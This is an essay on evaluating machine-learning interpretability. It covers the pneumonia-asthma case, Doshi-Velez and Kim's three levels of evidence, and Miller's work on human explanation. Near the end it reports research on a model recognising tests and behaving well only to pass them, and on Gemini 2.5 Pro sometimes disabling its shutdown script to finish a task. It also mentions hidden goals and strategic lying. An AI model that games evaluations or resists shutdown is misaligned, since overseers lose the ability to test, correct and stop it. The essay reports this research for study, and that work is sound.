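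Lipton had similarly argued that people demand interpretability when the formal objective, accuracy on a test set, doesn't reflect the real consequences of using the model. A hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and legality, but developers typically can't optimise the last two directly. Lipton also included cases where the model is used in conditions that differ from its training data, sometimes because people react to the model. For example, a borrower can raise her credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves her debt ratio but not her ability to repay.

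Lipton argues that if people ask for an interpretation, the usual scores must be leaving something out. This inference is weaker than Doshi-Velez and Kim's, because people can ask for explanations out of habit. Lipton warned of this too, writing that a desire for transparency may be only a concession to institutional bias against new methods.

### The pneumonia model

The case of the pneumonia patients with asthma goes back to the mid-1990s, when researchers in a multi-institution project trained models to predict which patients would die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients, which is cheaper and also safer for the low-risk patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.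 AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

The team was also trying a less accurate system that learned readable rules. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the system produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and get care sooner.

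The models had learned the risk of death under the care that patients actually received. The hospitals needed to know the risk of death if a patient went home, and nothing in the objective represented that. For asthmatics, the two risks point in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 30% would die at home. A test set drawn from hospital records would score two models like this, using the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival):

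| Predicted risk for asthmatics | Safe for deciding who goes home? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | no | 0.0475 |
| 30% | yes | 0.11 |

The dangerous model has less than half the error of the safe one. Testing on a million more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't change this, because those patients would have received the same care. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana stressed that models get high accuracy on test sets for predicting the wrong things.

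The team rejected the neural networks because they worried about patterns they couldn't see, not because of the asthma rule itself. They assumed the networks had learned that rule too, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatics. But if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The team decided to go ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing the weight.

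The clue to the problem came from a different model trained on the same data, not from looking inside a network. Doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to explain what it meant.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a model that adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

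A doctor can look at each curve separately. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and Caruana says it is as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. It also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that better care was again the cause, and recommended investigating before anyone edited those terms.

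Inspecting the model revealed the fault in its asthma term. An expert can set the term to zero or redraw it as a positive risk, but the records can't show how large that risk should be, because hospitals seldom sent asthmatics home. Sending more of them home to collect the data would be unethical.

The pattern is a mistake only for some purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer setting prices should keep it, since the insurer wants to predict deaths under ordinary care. Whether an objective is incomplete depends on what people will use the model for, which they can't learn by inspecting the model.

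### From an incomplete objective to a useful explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible. This worked in the pneumonia case because the fault appeared as a readable rule and was seen by doctors who could recognize it, but it won't always work.

An explanation describes what a model uses, so it can't include information the model never had. If a system that gives advice on cholesterol doesn't take into account whether patients will take their pills, an explanation of its advice will list factors such as cholesterol readings and doses. A doctor may notice the omission, but reading the system's objective would have revealed it sooner. People may also fail to recognise a fault in what the model does use. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) gives the example of a loan model that uses addresses, or some combination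 of features, as a proxy for race. Someone reading an explanation of that model would notice the problem only if they already knew that those features were a proxy.

Sometimes people can fix the objective instead. Lipton suggested richer objectives and performance measures, including cost-sensitive learning, which could count a death at home as far worse than a needless admission. This would help in some cases, but not with the pneumonia data, where the recorded outcomes don't show what would happen if asthmatics were sent home. Lipton also considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Such a system could discover that asthma is dangerous, but only by sending asthmatics home. It would also need a well-defined objective, so Lipton doubted that it would help with aims like fairness that people struggle to define.

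### Krishnan's case against interpretability

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, challenges the common view that machine learning has an important "black box problem". The argument has two halves.

One argument is that "interpretable" and related words have no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property captures them. Definitions refer to what people can understand but don't specify whether people should understand the prediction, the mechanism or the justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with someone who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. Similarly, the refused loan applicant might learn exactly how two late payments lowered her score and still not know whether they are a good reason to refuse her.

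The distinction between causes and justifications is important, but the complaint about vagueness can be met with Lipton's answer that anyone making a claim can choose a definition and state it. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concepts.

The other half is stronger. People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, and if they treat its absence as the problem, they overlook other solutions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sets out Krishnan's answers for three such aims:

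- Justification: a doctor needs grounds for believing a prediction. Krishnan appeals to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, so a good track record is enough.
- Non-discrimination: people can detect bias from the distribution of outcomes, and can correct it with techniques that don't require an explanation.
- Reconciliation: when a doctor and a model disagree, it is enough to know which features the model considered.

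Krishnan is most convincing on discrimination. If a bank approves 60% of men and 40% of women with similar repayment records, it can find this out by counting approvals. Explaining one refusal would be a much worse way to look for the gap. But counting works only for groups that somebody thought to compare, and Doshi-Velez and Kim also worried about biases that nobody had considered.

The pneumonia networks are a difficult case for Krishnan's answer on justification, because by the usual test they were the most reliable models available. Krishnan could reply that they were never reliable for deciding who should go home. That is true, but the team still had to find it out. They could have learned it without a readable model, by asking the doctors at the start whether hospitals treated some patients differently, but in fact the rule prompted them to ask.

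Buijsman thinks Krishnan's solution for reconciliation is unlikely to work, because in experiments, showing people which features mattered has done little to improve their decisions.

### The comparison with human decision-makers

Buijsman describes a 2019 argument by the philosopher Alex John London that there is no reason to hold machines to a higher standard than people, because doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they work, and people are imperfect at explaining their decisions. If the explainable model is less accurate, using it leads to more missed diagnoses.

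Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make a more general case. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the argument with two premises:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
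2. If they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.

Lipton had already conceded much of the first premise by counting people as interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, since the process that produces a person's explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. But people also use such explanations to disguise discrimination, as in college admissions, and Lipton warned against reproducing that behaviour at scale. On this view, people's unreliable reasons are a poor argument for building machines that also give unreliable reasons.

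Hill rejects the second premise. Human reasoning is opaque in fairly stable and uniform ways that people have long experience with, while AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. AI systems may therefore make mistakes that no person would make, such as discriminating in new and better-hidden ways. The pneumonia case is a good example, because even a doctor who can't explain a hunch is very unlikely to treat asthma as a reason to send a pneumonia patient home.

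Hill concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency. This doesn't quite follow, because long testing might protect people from strange mistakes just as well. Hill nearly grants this, saying there might be no relevant difference if there were one kind of opaque AI and people had watched it for a long time and found it as predictable as humans. That is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's second condition, and it is why pilots can rely on collision avoidance without an explanation.

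### Which aims survive

A bank can check a model's accuracy, measure trade-offs and compare known groups without explaining the model. Robbins goes further and argues that the explanations available for opaque models have no ethical value. An explanation is unnecessary where someone can verify the output. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor will do a biopsy, and how the model reached that result no longer matters.

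Robbins's argument holds when a model reports a danger, but not when it reports that there is none. If the model calls a melanoma harmless, doctors may never do the biopsy that would reveal the mistake. Likewise, the direct way to check that a pneumonia patient is safe at home is to send the patient home, which could be dangerous. Finding unsuspected faults is therefore still a reason to explain a model when checking its answers is dangerous or when only one kind of answer gets checked, provided someone can recognise the fault.

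Scientific understanding is easier to defend as a reason to explain a model, and Robbins agrees. If an accurate cancer model relies on a feature that nobody had connected with cancer, researchers have a new hypothesis to test, so the explanation can be useful even if it is partly wrong.

People also need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. If the loan applicant's file contains someone else's late payments, the bank only has to show her the data. But if she accepts the data and thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion from it, Buijsman argues that she needs to know the reasoning, and that data and performance figures are not enough, however accurate the model is on average.

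Buijsman doesn't think current methods can explain opaque models well enough for this, and proposes that a person should be able to explain the decision instead. A loan officer could use an opaque model for support, as long as the officer could justify a refusal without referring to it. This would require officers to keep thinking for themselves, which may be hard. In an experiment Buijsman cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with help from an AI system. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75% accurate one.

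## Three levels of evidence for an explanation method

Suppose a bank has good reason to explain its refusals. Its loan network now uses 40 features, and a vendor sells a method that explains each refusal with a list of at most five of them, along with the points each took off the applicant's score. The vendor calls the method interpretable. Before believing this, Doshi-Velez and Kim would want to know who had tested the method and on what task. They sort the possible evidence into three levels:

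| Level | Who takes part | Task | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts, such as loan officers | The real task, or part of it | The method helps these people do this job |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one | People can understand and use this kind of explanation |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A calculation, such as counting features | The method does better on that measure |

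### Loan officers with real files

In an application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in the work the explanations are meant to help with. The researcher measures how well the work goes, for instance whether the experts find more errors or discriminate less. The experts can do the whole task or a shorter version, and the shorter version makes it easier to find volunteers.

The bank could give its officers 100 refused applications, including 20 that it knows mistakenly contain the credit record of a stranger with the same name. One group gets no explanations, a second gets the five-feature lists, and a third gets notes written by an experienced colleague. The bank counts the mistakes each group finds. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider human explanations an important baseline. If the colleague's notes help a lot and the lists help only a little, the lists could be much better.

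Testing at this level is expensive because officers have to leave their normal work and somebody has to prepare files for which the right answer is known. The bank learns directly whether the method does what it bought it for, but much less about whether the same lists would help an insurance company. This level therefore suits researchers who have a particular application in mind.

### Lay people with simpler tasks

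Human-grounded evaluation replaces the real job with a simpler one that most people can do. It costs less because nobody has to pay specialists, and there are far more people to recruit. It suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have very little time. An artificial task also lets the experimenter hold other things constant, such as the difficulty of the decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three experiments:

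- **Binary forced choice:** people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- **Forward simulation:** people see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** people see an input, an explanation and the output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

Doshi-Velez and Kim count Chang and colleagues' intruder test as a kind of forward simulation, because people have to distinguish the topic model's true output from a corrupted version.

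The vendor's method explains only refusals, so in a forward simulation test, anyone who sees a list knows that the network refused the loan and can score 100% without reading it. The experimenter would have to get the method to explain approvals too.

Ideally, these tests measure the explanation alone, whether or not the model's prediction was correct. A person who correctly predicts that the model will wrongly refuse a loan therefore gets full marks. This is sensible for comparing explanations across models of different quality, but a loan officer's job is to notice that the refusal was a mistake, which forward simulation doesn't test.

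Simplified tasks can also mislead in less obvious ways. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes an experiment in which people received advice on the nutritional content of meals. They preferred one type of explanation when they had to predict the system's answers and another when they had to make the decisions themselves. Researchers therefore need to check a simplified task against the real one before relying on it.

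### Counting features

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal definition of interpretability as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. A common proxy is sparsity, which for the vendor's method means listing few features. A computer can score thousands of explanations this way overnight, and the evaluation doesn't require an ethics board's approval.

It also gives machine learning researchers a familiar kind of problem. There are 658,008 ways to choose five features out of 40, so finding the best five quickly is technically difficult, and researchers can make progress on it for years without talking to a loan officer.

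Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once someone has validated the type of model or the proxy, for example in human-grounded experiments. If experiments have shown that people can use short decision trees, a researcher can reasonably report a more accurate short tree without testing people again. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow proxies when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

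*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, collects several good arguments for testing explanation methods without people. Participants in user studies may favour simple explanations that match their expectations, and penalise methods that describe the network more closely. The results of these studies are also hard to replicate or compare. Finally, small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many for people to judge.

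The first of these arguments supports measuring faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning) separately from people's opinions, and the last supports using proxies for screening. Neither shows that an explanation with a better score is more useful to anyone.

### A short list that hides the mistake

The vendor's method could do well on sparsity and still be useless to the officers. Consider one applicant whose file contains eight entries from a stranger's credit record. The numbers are invented, and the network approves any score of zero or above:

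| Part of the file | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Starting score | +5.5 |
| Share of income going to debt | −1.0 |
| Age of accounts | −0.9 |
| Time in current job | −0.8 |
| Size of loan | −0.7 |
| Savings | −0.6 |
| Eight entries about a stranger | −0.4 each, −3.2 in total |
| **Final score** | **−1.7** |

Without the stranger's record, her score would be 1.5 and she would get the loan. But each wrong entry affects her score less than any of the five true facts, so none of the wrong entries is listed. The officer checks the five listed facts against her documents, finds them correct and upholds the refusal.

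The method is much sparser than a rival that lists all 13 features, although the rival would have shown the officer the stranger's entries. The method would probably do well with lay people too, and many would prefer its shorter list. If they see five things counting against the applicant, they will probably predict a refusal, which is correct. If asked what would change the decision, they might suggest paying off her debts and waiting until her accounts are older. This is also correct, because removing those two deductions raises her score to 0.2, but she could spend years following that advice because of the bank's own mistake.

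Only the experiment with officers would reveal the problem. The officers might find nine of the 20 mistakes without explanations but only seven with the lists, because the lists direct their attention to facts that are true. If they found 14 with the colleague's notes, the bank would also know that better explanations were possible.

Even this result would be limited, because the same lists might still be good enough for an officer who only wants to know which true facts weighed most heavily.

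### The evaluation has to match the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim's central rule is that the type of evaluation should match the claim. They compare a mismatch to a paper about reliability that reports only accuracy. If the vendor claims only that its lists are shorter than its competitors', counting features is enough. If it claims that ordinary people can follow the lists, it needs to test them with ordinary people. If it claims that the lists help officers catch mistakes, it needs to test them with officers, or at least with people doing something very close to an officer's job.

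The rule therefore doesn't require every paper to include a user study. A mathematician who finds a faster way to choose five features has made a contribution and doesn't need to test it with loan officers. A paper breaks the rule when its stated goal is trust or accountability but its experiments only count features.

Researchers can also appear to follow the rule while forgetting the condition attached to proxies. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that reporting a sparser method assumes human experiments have shown that sparsity is an appropriate measure. Often nobody has run those experiments. Sparsity is not an appropriate measure for the officers in the example, since the longer list is better.

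*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) reported that only a few studies had compared other proxies with people's ratings, and all of them found weak correlations. One such proxy was a software score for how closely a written explanation matches a reference text. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) examined the usual metrics for explanations that describe what would have to change for a different outcome. These metrics were also only weakly related to people's ratings, and the relationship varied a lot between datasets. Combining several metrics didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings, and the predictions often got worse as more metrics were added.

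These studies compare proxies with how people rate explanations, and the meal experiment found that people's preferences may not predict their performance. So a proxy that matches ratings badly could in principle still predict how many mistakes officers find, but someone who wants to use it for that purpose would have to show that it does.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) propose doing this in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They complain that researchers still treat the levels separately and optimise metrics without checking whether those metrics are related to any practical benefit. They would treat "sparsity is good" as a hypothesis about a particular task, and judge a metric by how well it predicts people's performance on that task.

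The bank could test officers with lists of three, five, eight and 13 features. The five-feature list accounts for 4 of the applicant's 7.2 deducted points, or 56%, and the 13-feature list accounts for all of them. If officers find more mistakes when this percentage is higher, the bank could use it to screen hundreds of versions of the method and try only the best few on officers. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a validated metric saves effort but doesn't fully replace tests on people.

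### A matrix of tasks and methods

Validating every proxy separately for every job would take too long, so Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way to learn from many experiments at once. They described a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method, where each cell records how well people did that task with that method. For example, one cell might show how much a decision tree with fewer than four levels helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30.

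They suggest analysing the table the way a film website predicts what its customers will like. Matrix factorisation gives each task i a short list of numbers u, and each method j a short list v, chosen so that

score(i, j) ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

Here is a toy version with two numbers each and invented scores:

| Task | Five-feature list (3, 1) | Similar past cases (2, 3) | 13-feature list (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
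| Decision at a bedside (3, 1) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Checking a refusal (1, 3) | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| New task | 7 | ? | 5 |

The new task's numbers must satisfy 3u₁ + u₂ = 7 and u₁ + 3u₂ = 5, so u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1. This gives a predicted score for similar past cases of 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7 without running that experiment. The arithmetic doesn't determine what the two numbers mean, so researchers would have to guess and then test the guess. For example, the first might reflect how rushed people are and the second how much detail they need.

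Doshi-Velez and Kim offered some guesses in advance. They thought that tasks might differ in four ways:

- whether the person wants to understand the model in general (global) or one decision (local)
- which part of the problem is incomplete, and how badly
- how much time the person has
- what the person already knows

Stopping a medical error at the bedside may resemble moderating social media posts, because both involve a quick decision about one case. A scientist studying a large biological dataset, however, can spend days on the output and wants general patterns.

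For methods, their main idea was the cognitive chunk, the basic unit of an explanation. A chunk may be a raw feature, a typical example, or a group such as "neurological disorder" that an expert treats as one thing. The number of chunks, how they are organised and combined, and whether the explanation includes uncertainty may all matter. Five typical examples contain much more information than five features, so counting chunks without considering their form is a poor way to compare explanations.

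The refused applicant's outcome would depend on how the method groups features into chunks. If it treated her credit record as one chunk, "credit record: −3.2" would top the list and the officer would look at it first. The list would still have only five lines. An experimenter could test this cheaply on lay people by hiding mistakes in made-up files and varying only how the list groups the features.

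Nobody appears to have built the matrix of tasks and methods, and cost is one obvious reason. A fairly small table of ten tasks and ten methods has 100 cells, so testing each cell with 30 experts would take 3,000 expert sessions. Doshi-Velez and Kim knew the matrix would be expensive, and called for shared collections of realistic problems with experts available to work on them. One collection might contain loan cases in which a system has to help a lawyer look for discrimination.

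Some existing studies are partial substitutes for the matrix. Researchers have planted hidden triggers in image networks and compared how well different methods help people find them, which gives roughly one row of the matrix for one artificial task. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention several other projects that test explanations on people, but they don't want a single universal benchmark because the people and goals differ so much between fields. This is a fair objection to ranking all methods on one scale, but a weaker objection to the matrix, which was meant to find out which of those differences matter.

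### Judging methods by what people can do with them

By 2023, some AI safety researchers were calling for interpretability to meet the standards of engineering. On this view, an interpretation is good to the extent that it is useful. A useful one might help people predict what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs, change its behaviour in a controlled way, or replace it with something simpler.

Suppose a researcher notices that one unit in the bank's network is active whenever an applicant has late payments, and calls it the late-payment unit. The label is only a hypothesis. Checking it on more applicants helps a little, but the unit could be responding to something else that people with late payments have in common. If switching the unit off stops late payments from affecting the network's output, and the effect of everything else stays the same, the label has proved useful.

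This standard is stricter than requiring numbers, because a measurement can be precise and falsifiable but irrelevant to practice. Scoring a method on the quantity it was designed to optimise is especially uninformative, as when the vendor praises a five-feature method for listing few features.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had tried to explain networks by working out the computations inside them, announced that it was moving in this direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call the new approach "pragmatic interpretability". A project should have a "North Star", a meaningful step towards making advanced AI go well, and a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. These tasks stand in for problems with future models that nobody can study yet, whereas Doshi-Velez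 and Kim's proxies stand in for people's understanding.

Sparse autoencoders are a major reason for the change. These tools represent a network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that people can understand what each item means. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reproduced the original activity and how few items they used. The scores improved, but Nanda and colleagues write that it was unclear what a lower error meant. They learned more from practical tests, which mostly contradicted their expectation that classifiers using the dictionary items would cope better with unfamiliar data. The tools were still good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

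Sparsity had again been used to measure success before anyone had checked what it predicted. The team was well funded and knew the field well, so the condition on proxies is evidently easy to neglect.

Nanda and colleagues' favourite success came from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its internal activity associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find the direction, and their understanding of the model was very incomplete. Nanda and colleagues note the difficulty of making sure, in experiments like this, that the new behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention.

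Judging methods by their use can also show that a problem doesn't need interpretability tools. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation.

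Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully, but now gives more weight to work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### When does success carry over?

The most serious objection to judging methods by use is that success on one task doesn't show where else a method will work. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. Their answer is to keep looking for ways the test could fail to reflect the real goal, and to replace the test when it does.

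Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this leaves out the main difficulty. In their view, a successful test supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that fit the test result but would fail on the real goal. They list methods that worked at first but later failed. Edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity failed on unfamiliar data.

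Suppose the bank adopts the list with "credit record" as one chunk, and officers now find 18 of the 20 mistakes. The list may lead them to check whatever mattered most to the decision, or they may have noticed that a large deduction for "credit record" usually means a mix-up of names. Both possibilities fit the result equally well, but if next year's mistakes are mistyped incomes, the lists will keep helping only if the first is true. A better score on the same 100 files wouldn't show which is true, but a small experiment with mistyped incomes could.

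In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI goes further, arguing that part of the field should keep trying to understand networks completely. Gao compares using a method that works for unknown reasons to fixing broken software by changing settings until the problem goes away. The fix may last, but nobody can tell what will break it. One reader replied that complete understanding is probably impossible, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind.

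The reader may well be right about complete understanding, but the bank only needs to know why officers find more mistakes with the new list, which is a much smaller question. Nanda and colleagues can accept this too, since they count testing a prediction based on an explanation as a good proxy task. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much effort should go into understanding that has no use yet. Another reader objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its practical benefits. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they think too many already do.

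Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a matrix for testing by experiment whether a method that works on one task also works on others. Each column would hold one method's results on different tasks, and a successful audit of one model would fill in only one cell.

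## How people understand and use explanations

In machine learning, the researcher who built an explanation method usually also designed the explanations. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, expected this to go wrong. They borrowed their complaint from Alan Cooper, who had argued that software is often hard to use because programmers design it for themselves, a problem he called the inmates running the asylum. They wrote that most AI researchers were likewise building explanations for themselves rather than for the people who would receive them.

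A researcher who knows that the loan network has two hidden units may find a chart of their activity helpful, but can't easily tell whether it would help the refused applicant. Miller and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to start from what philosophers and psychologists had learned about explanation, and to test the results on people. When they looked through a workshop's reading list, they found little use of that research and little testing on people. They praised Ribeiro and colleagues, who had cited no social science but had worked out what people needed through their own experiments. They also accepted that a method in early development doesn't need such tests.

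*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey first posted in 2017, covers the older research at length. Most of that research concerns everyday explanations of particular events, such as a car crash or a colleague's odd behaviour. Only experiments can show how much of it applies to a bank's software, but it is a better starting point than a researcher's intuition.

### Why this rather than that?

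People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls the event the "fact" and the alternative the person had in mind the "foil." People often leave the foil unspoken, so "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?"

The linear loan model shows how much depends on Q. The applicant scored 3 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −1 for four-year-old accounts, two late payments and debt at 40% of income, and needed zero. Suppose she has a brother with a loan, and would have qualified herself a year ago:

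| Her question | The other case | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me instead of approving me? | Her own file with a score of 0 | One late payment, or a tenth of her income in debt, or two years of account age |
| Why did you refuse me when you approved my brother? | Accounts 4 years, 2 late payments, debt 20%: score 1 | Her debt |
| Why did you refuse me when I would have qualified last year? | Accounts 3 years, no late payments, debt 40%: score 0.5 | Her late payments |

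Debt takes four points off her score, more than anything else, so a chart of deductions would put it at the top whichever question she asked. But debt can't explain what changed since last year, because she owed the same share of her income then.

The philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who wrote "The Mythos of Model Interpretability") argued that contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones, because the explainer needs only the differences between two cases. The bank can answer the question about last year without mentioning debt, but it has to know which question she is asking. If she writes only "Why did you refuse me?", Miller suggests a system could ask her for the foil or assume she is comparing herself with a normal case.

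Miller cites two philosophers who deny that every such question has a foil. They think people also ask about plain facts out of curiosity, and mostly ask about a contrast when something surprises them. A student might ask how credit scoring works out of curiosity, but an applicant who was refused credit is probably surprised, and so more likely to ask why they were refused rather than approved.

### Picking one or two causes

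Even when the explainer and the listener both know the foil, the alternative that an event is being compared with, several possible causes usually remain, and people name only one or two of them. The psychologist Denis Hilton diagrammed the causes in a story about a fatal car crash. The story was only a few paragraphs long, but his diagram had more than 20 events and 30 causes.

According to the studies Miller reviews, people tend to pick causes that are unusual, deliberate or recent. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals and because there was oxygen in the air, but people mention the seals because oxygen is present at every launch. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant who has made late payments and spends 40% of her income on debt. If nearly all the bank's applicants spend that much on debt, a human clerk would probably name her late payments, while a program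 that ranks causes by size would list her debt first. Both explanations would be true, because one point less of either would get her the loan.

The choice also depends on whose side the explainer takes. In the crash story, Mr. Jones takes an unusual route home and dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to finish a sentence beginning "if only" as a member of Jones's family would, and many changed the route. People who answered as a member of the teenager's family more often changed something the teenager had done. Similarly, from the same list of true causes, a bank might name a customer's late payments, while she might name the employer who paid her wages late.

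People may need more than one or two causes. Miller describes a study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether everything in them was correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). People understood the system best when the explanations were both sound and complete, and completeness mattered more. Explanations that were correct but left causes out were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. A short answer may satisfy someone asking about one decision but may not help them predict the next one.

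### Explanation as conversation

Someone explains something to someone, so Miller, following Hilton, treats explanation as a kind of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice described four rules that people in a cooperative conversation normally follow. A bank that followed them with the refused applicant would do roughly this:

- **Quality:** say only what it believes and has evidence for. It would not blame her debt without checking that the model uses debt.
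- **Quantity:** say enough and no more. A list of 40 features is too long, and she doesn't need to hear that she applied for a loan.
- **Relation:** be relevant. If she asks about last year, it would talk about what has changed since then.
- **Manner:** be clear and orderly. It would write "two late payments" instead of "variable 17".

The applicant can also ask a follow-up question, which a printed chart doesn't allow. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders from photographs. A user asks why it chose spider instead of beetle, learns that it found eight legs, and asks how it determined that. The program then highlights the legs so the user can check the count. Similarly, the applicant could ask which two payments were late, and might discover that one of them was someone else's.

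### The appeal of a simple story

Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told people about Cheryl, who had gained weight, felt tired and was nauseous. People preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had both mononucleosis and a stomach virus. This could be good reasoning, because three separate causes are usually less likely to occur together than one pregnancy is to occur.

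Tania Lombrozo therefore repeated the experiment with illnesses whose frequencies made the separate causes more likely than the single one. Miller reports that people still preferred the single cause, though less strongly, and chose the separate causes only when these were much more likely. The preference weakened further when Lombrozo gave people the joint probability instead of leaving them to work it out.

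Suppose the applicant's card company cuts her limit in the same week that the bank refuses her. Identity theft would explain both events. They could also have separate causes, if the bank refused her because of her late payments and the card company cut every customer's limit. If identity theft has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the late payments and the general cut are independent with chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 20, then the chance of both is 1 in 200, five times the chance of identity theft. Lombrozo's results suggest that some people would still choose identity theft as the explanation, at least until they were shown the 1 in 200 figure.

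People also prefer explanations that fit what they already believe. These preferences create a serious problem for evaluations that ask people whether they like an explanation. For example, a bank's model might rely mainly on postcodes, while an explanation method tells every refused applicant with debts that their debts are too high. This explanation is false, but people would probably rate it well because it is simple and fits what they believe about banks.

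An accurate explanation can also conflict with what experts believe. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia accurately described the model, and it was valuable because it contradicted what doctors believed. If researchers had chosen explanations by their agreement with medical opinion, they might have thrown out the one that revealed the danger.

People's approval of an explanation can't show that it describes the model accurately. Their approval would be better evidence if they already knew the right answer, for example because they had planted a flaw themselves, but then they would have little need for the explanation.

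Miller acknowledges that the most likely explanation may not be the most convincing, and writes that if the goal is to create trust, it may be better to give a less likely but more convincing one, so that the person acts "in some positive way". Allowing a bank to do this is dangerous, because an applicant it has refused wants to know why and whether she should object, while the bank may want her to stop asking. Research on what convinces people is equally useful for presenting true and false explanations.

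### Scientific models and everyday explanations

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compared the findings in Miller's survey with what machine learning researchers were producing. They found that most methods fit a simple model to part of a complicated one, and that researchers call the result an explanation. They thought it was more like a scientific model than an answer to somebody's question. Newton's physics is accurate enough for most engineering, and engineers can rely on it because they know it fails at very large and very small scales. Somebody who receives a simplified model of a bank's network also needs to know where the simplified model stops being accurate, and researchers rarely tell them.

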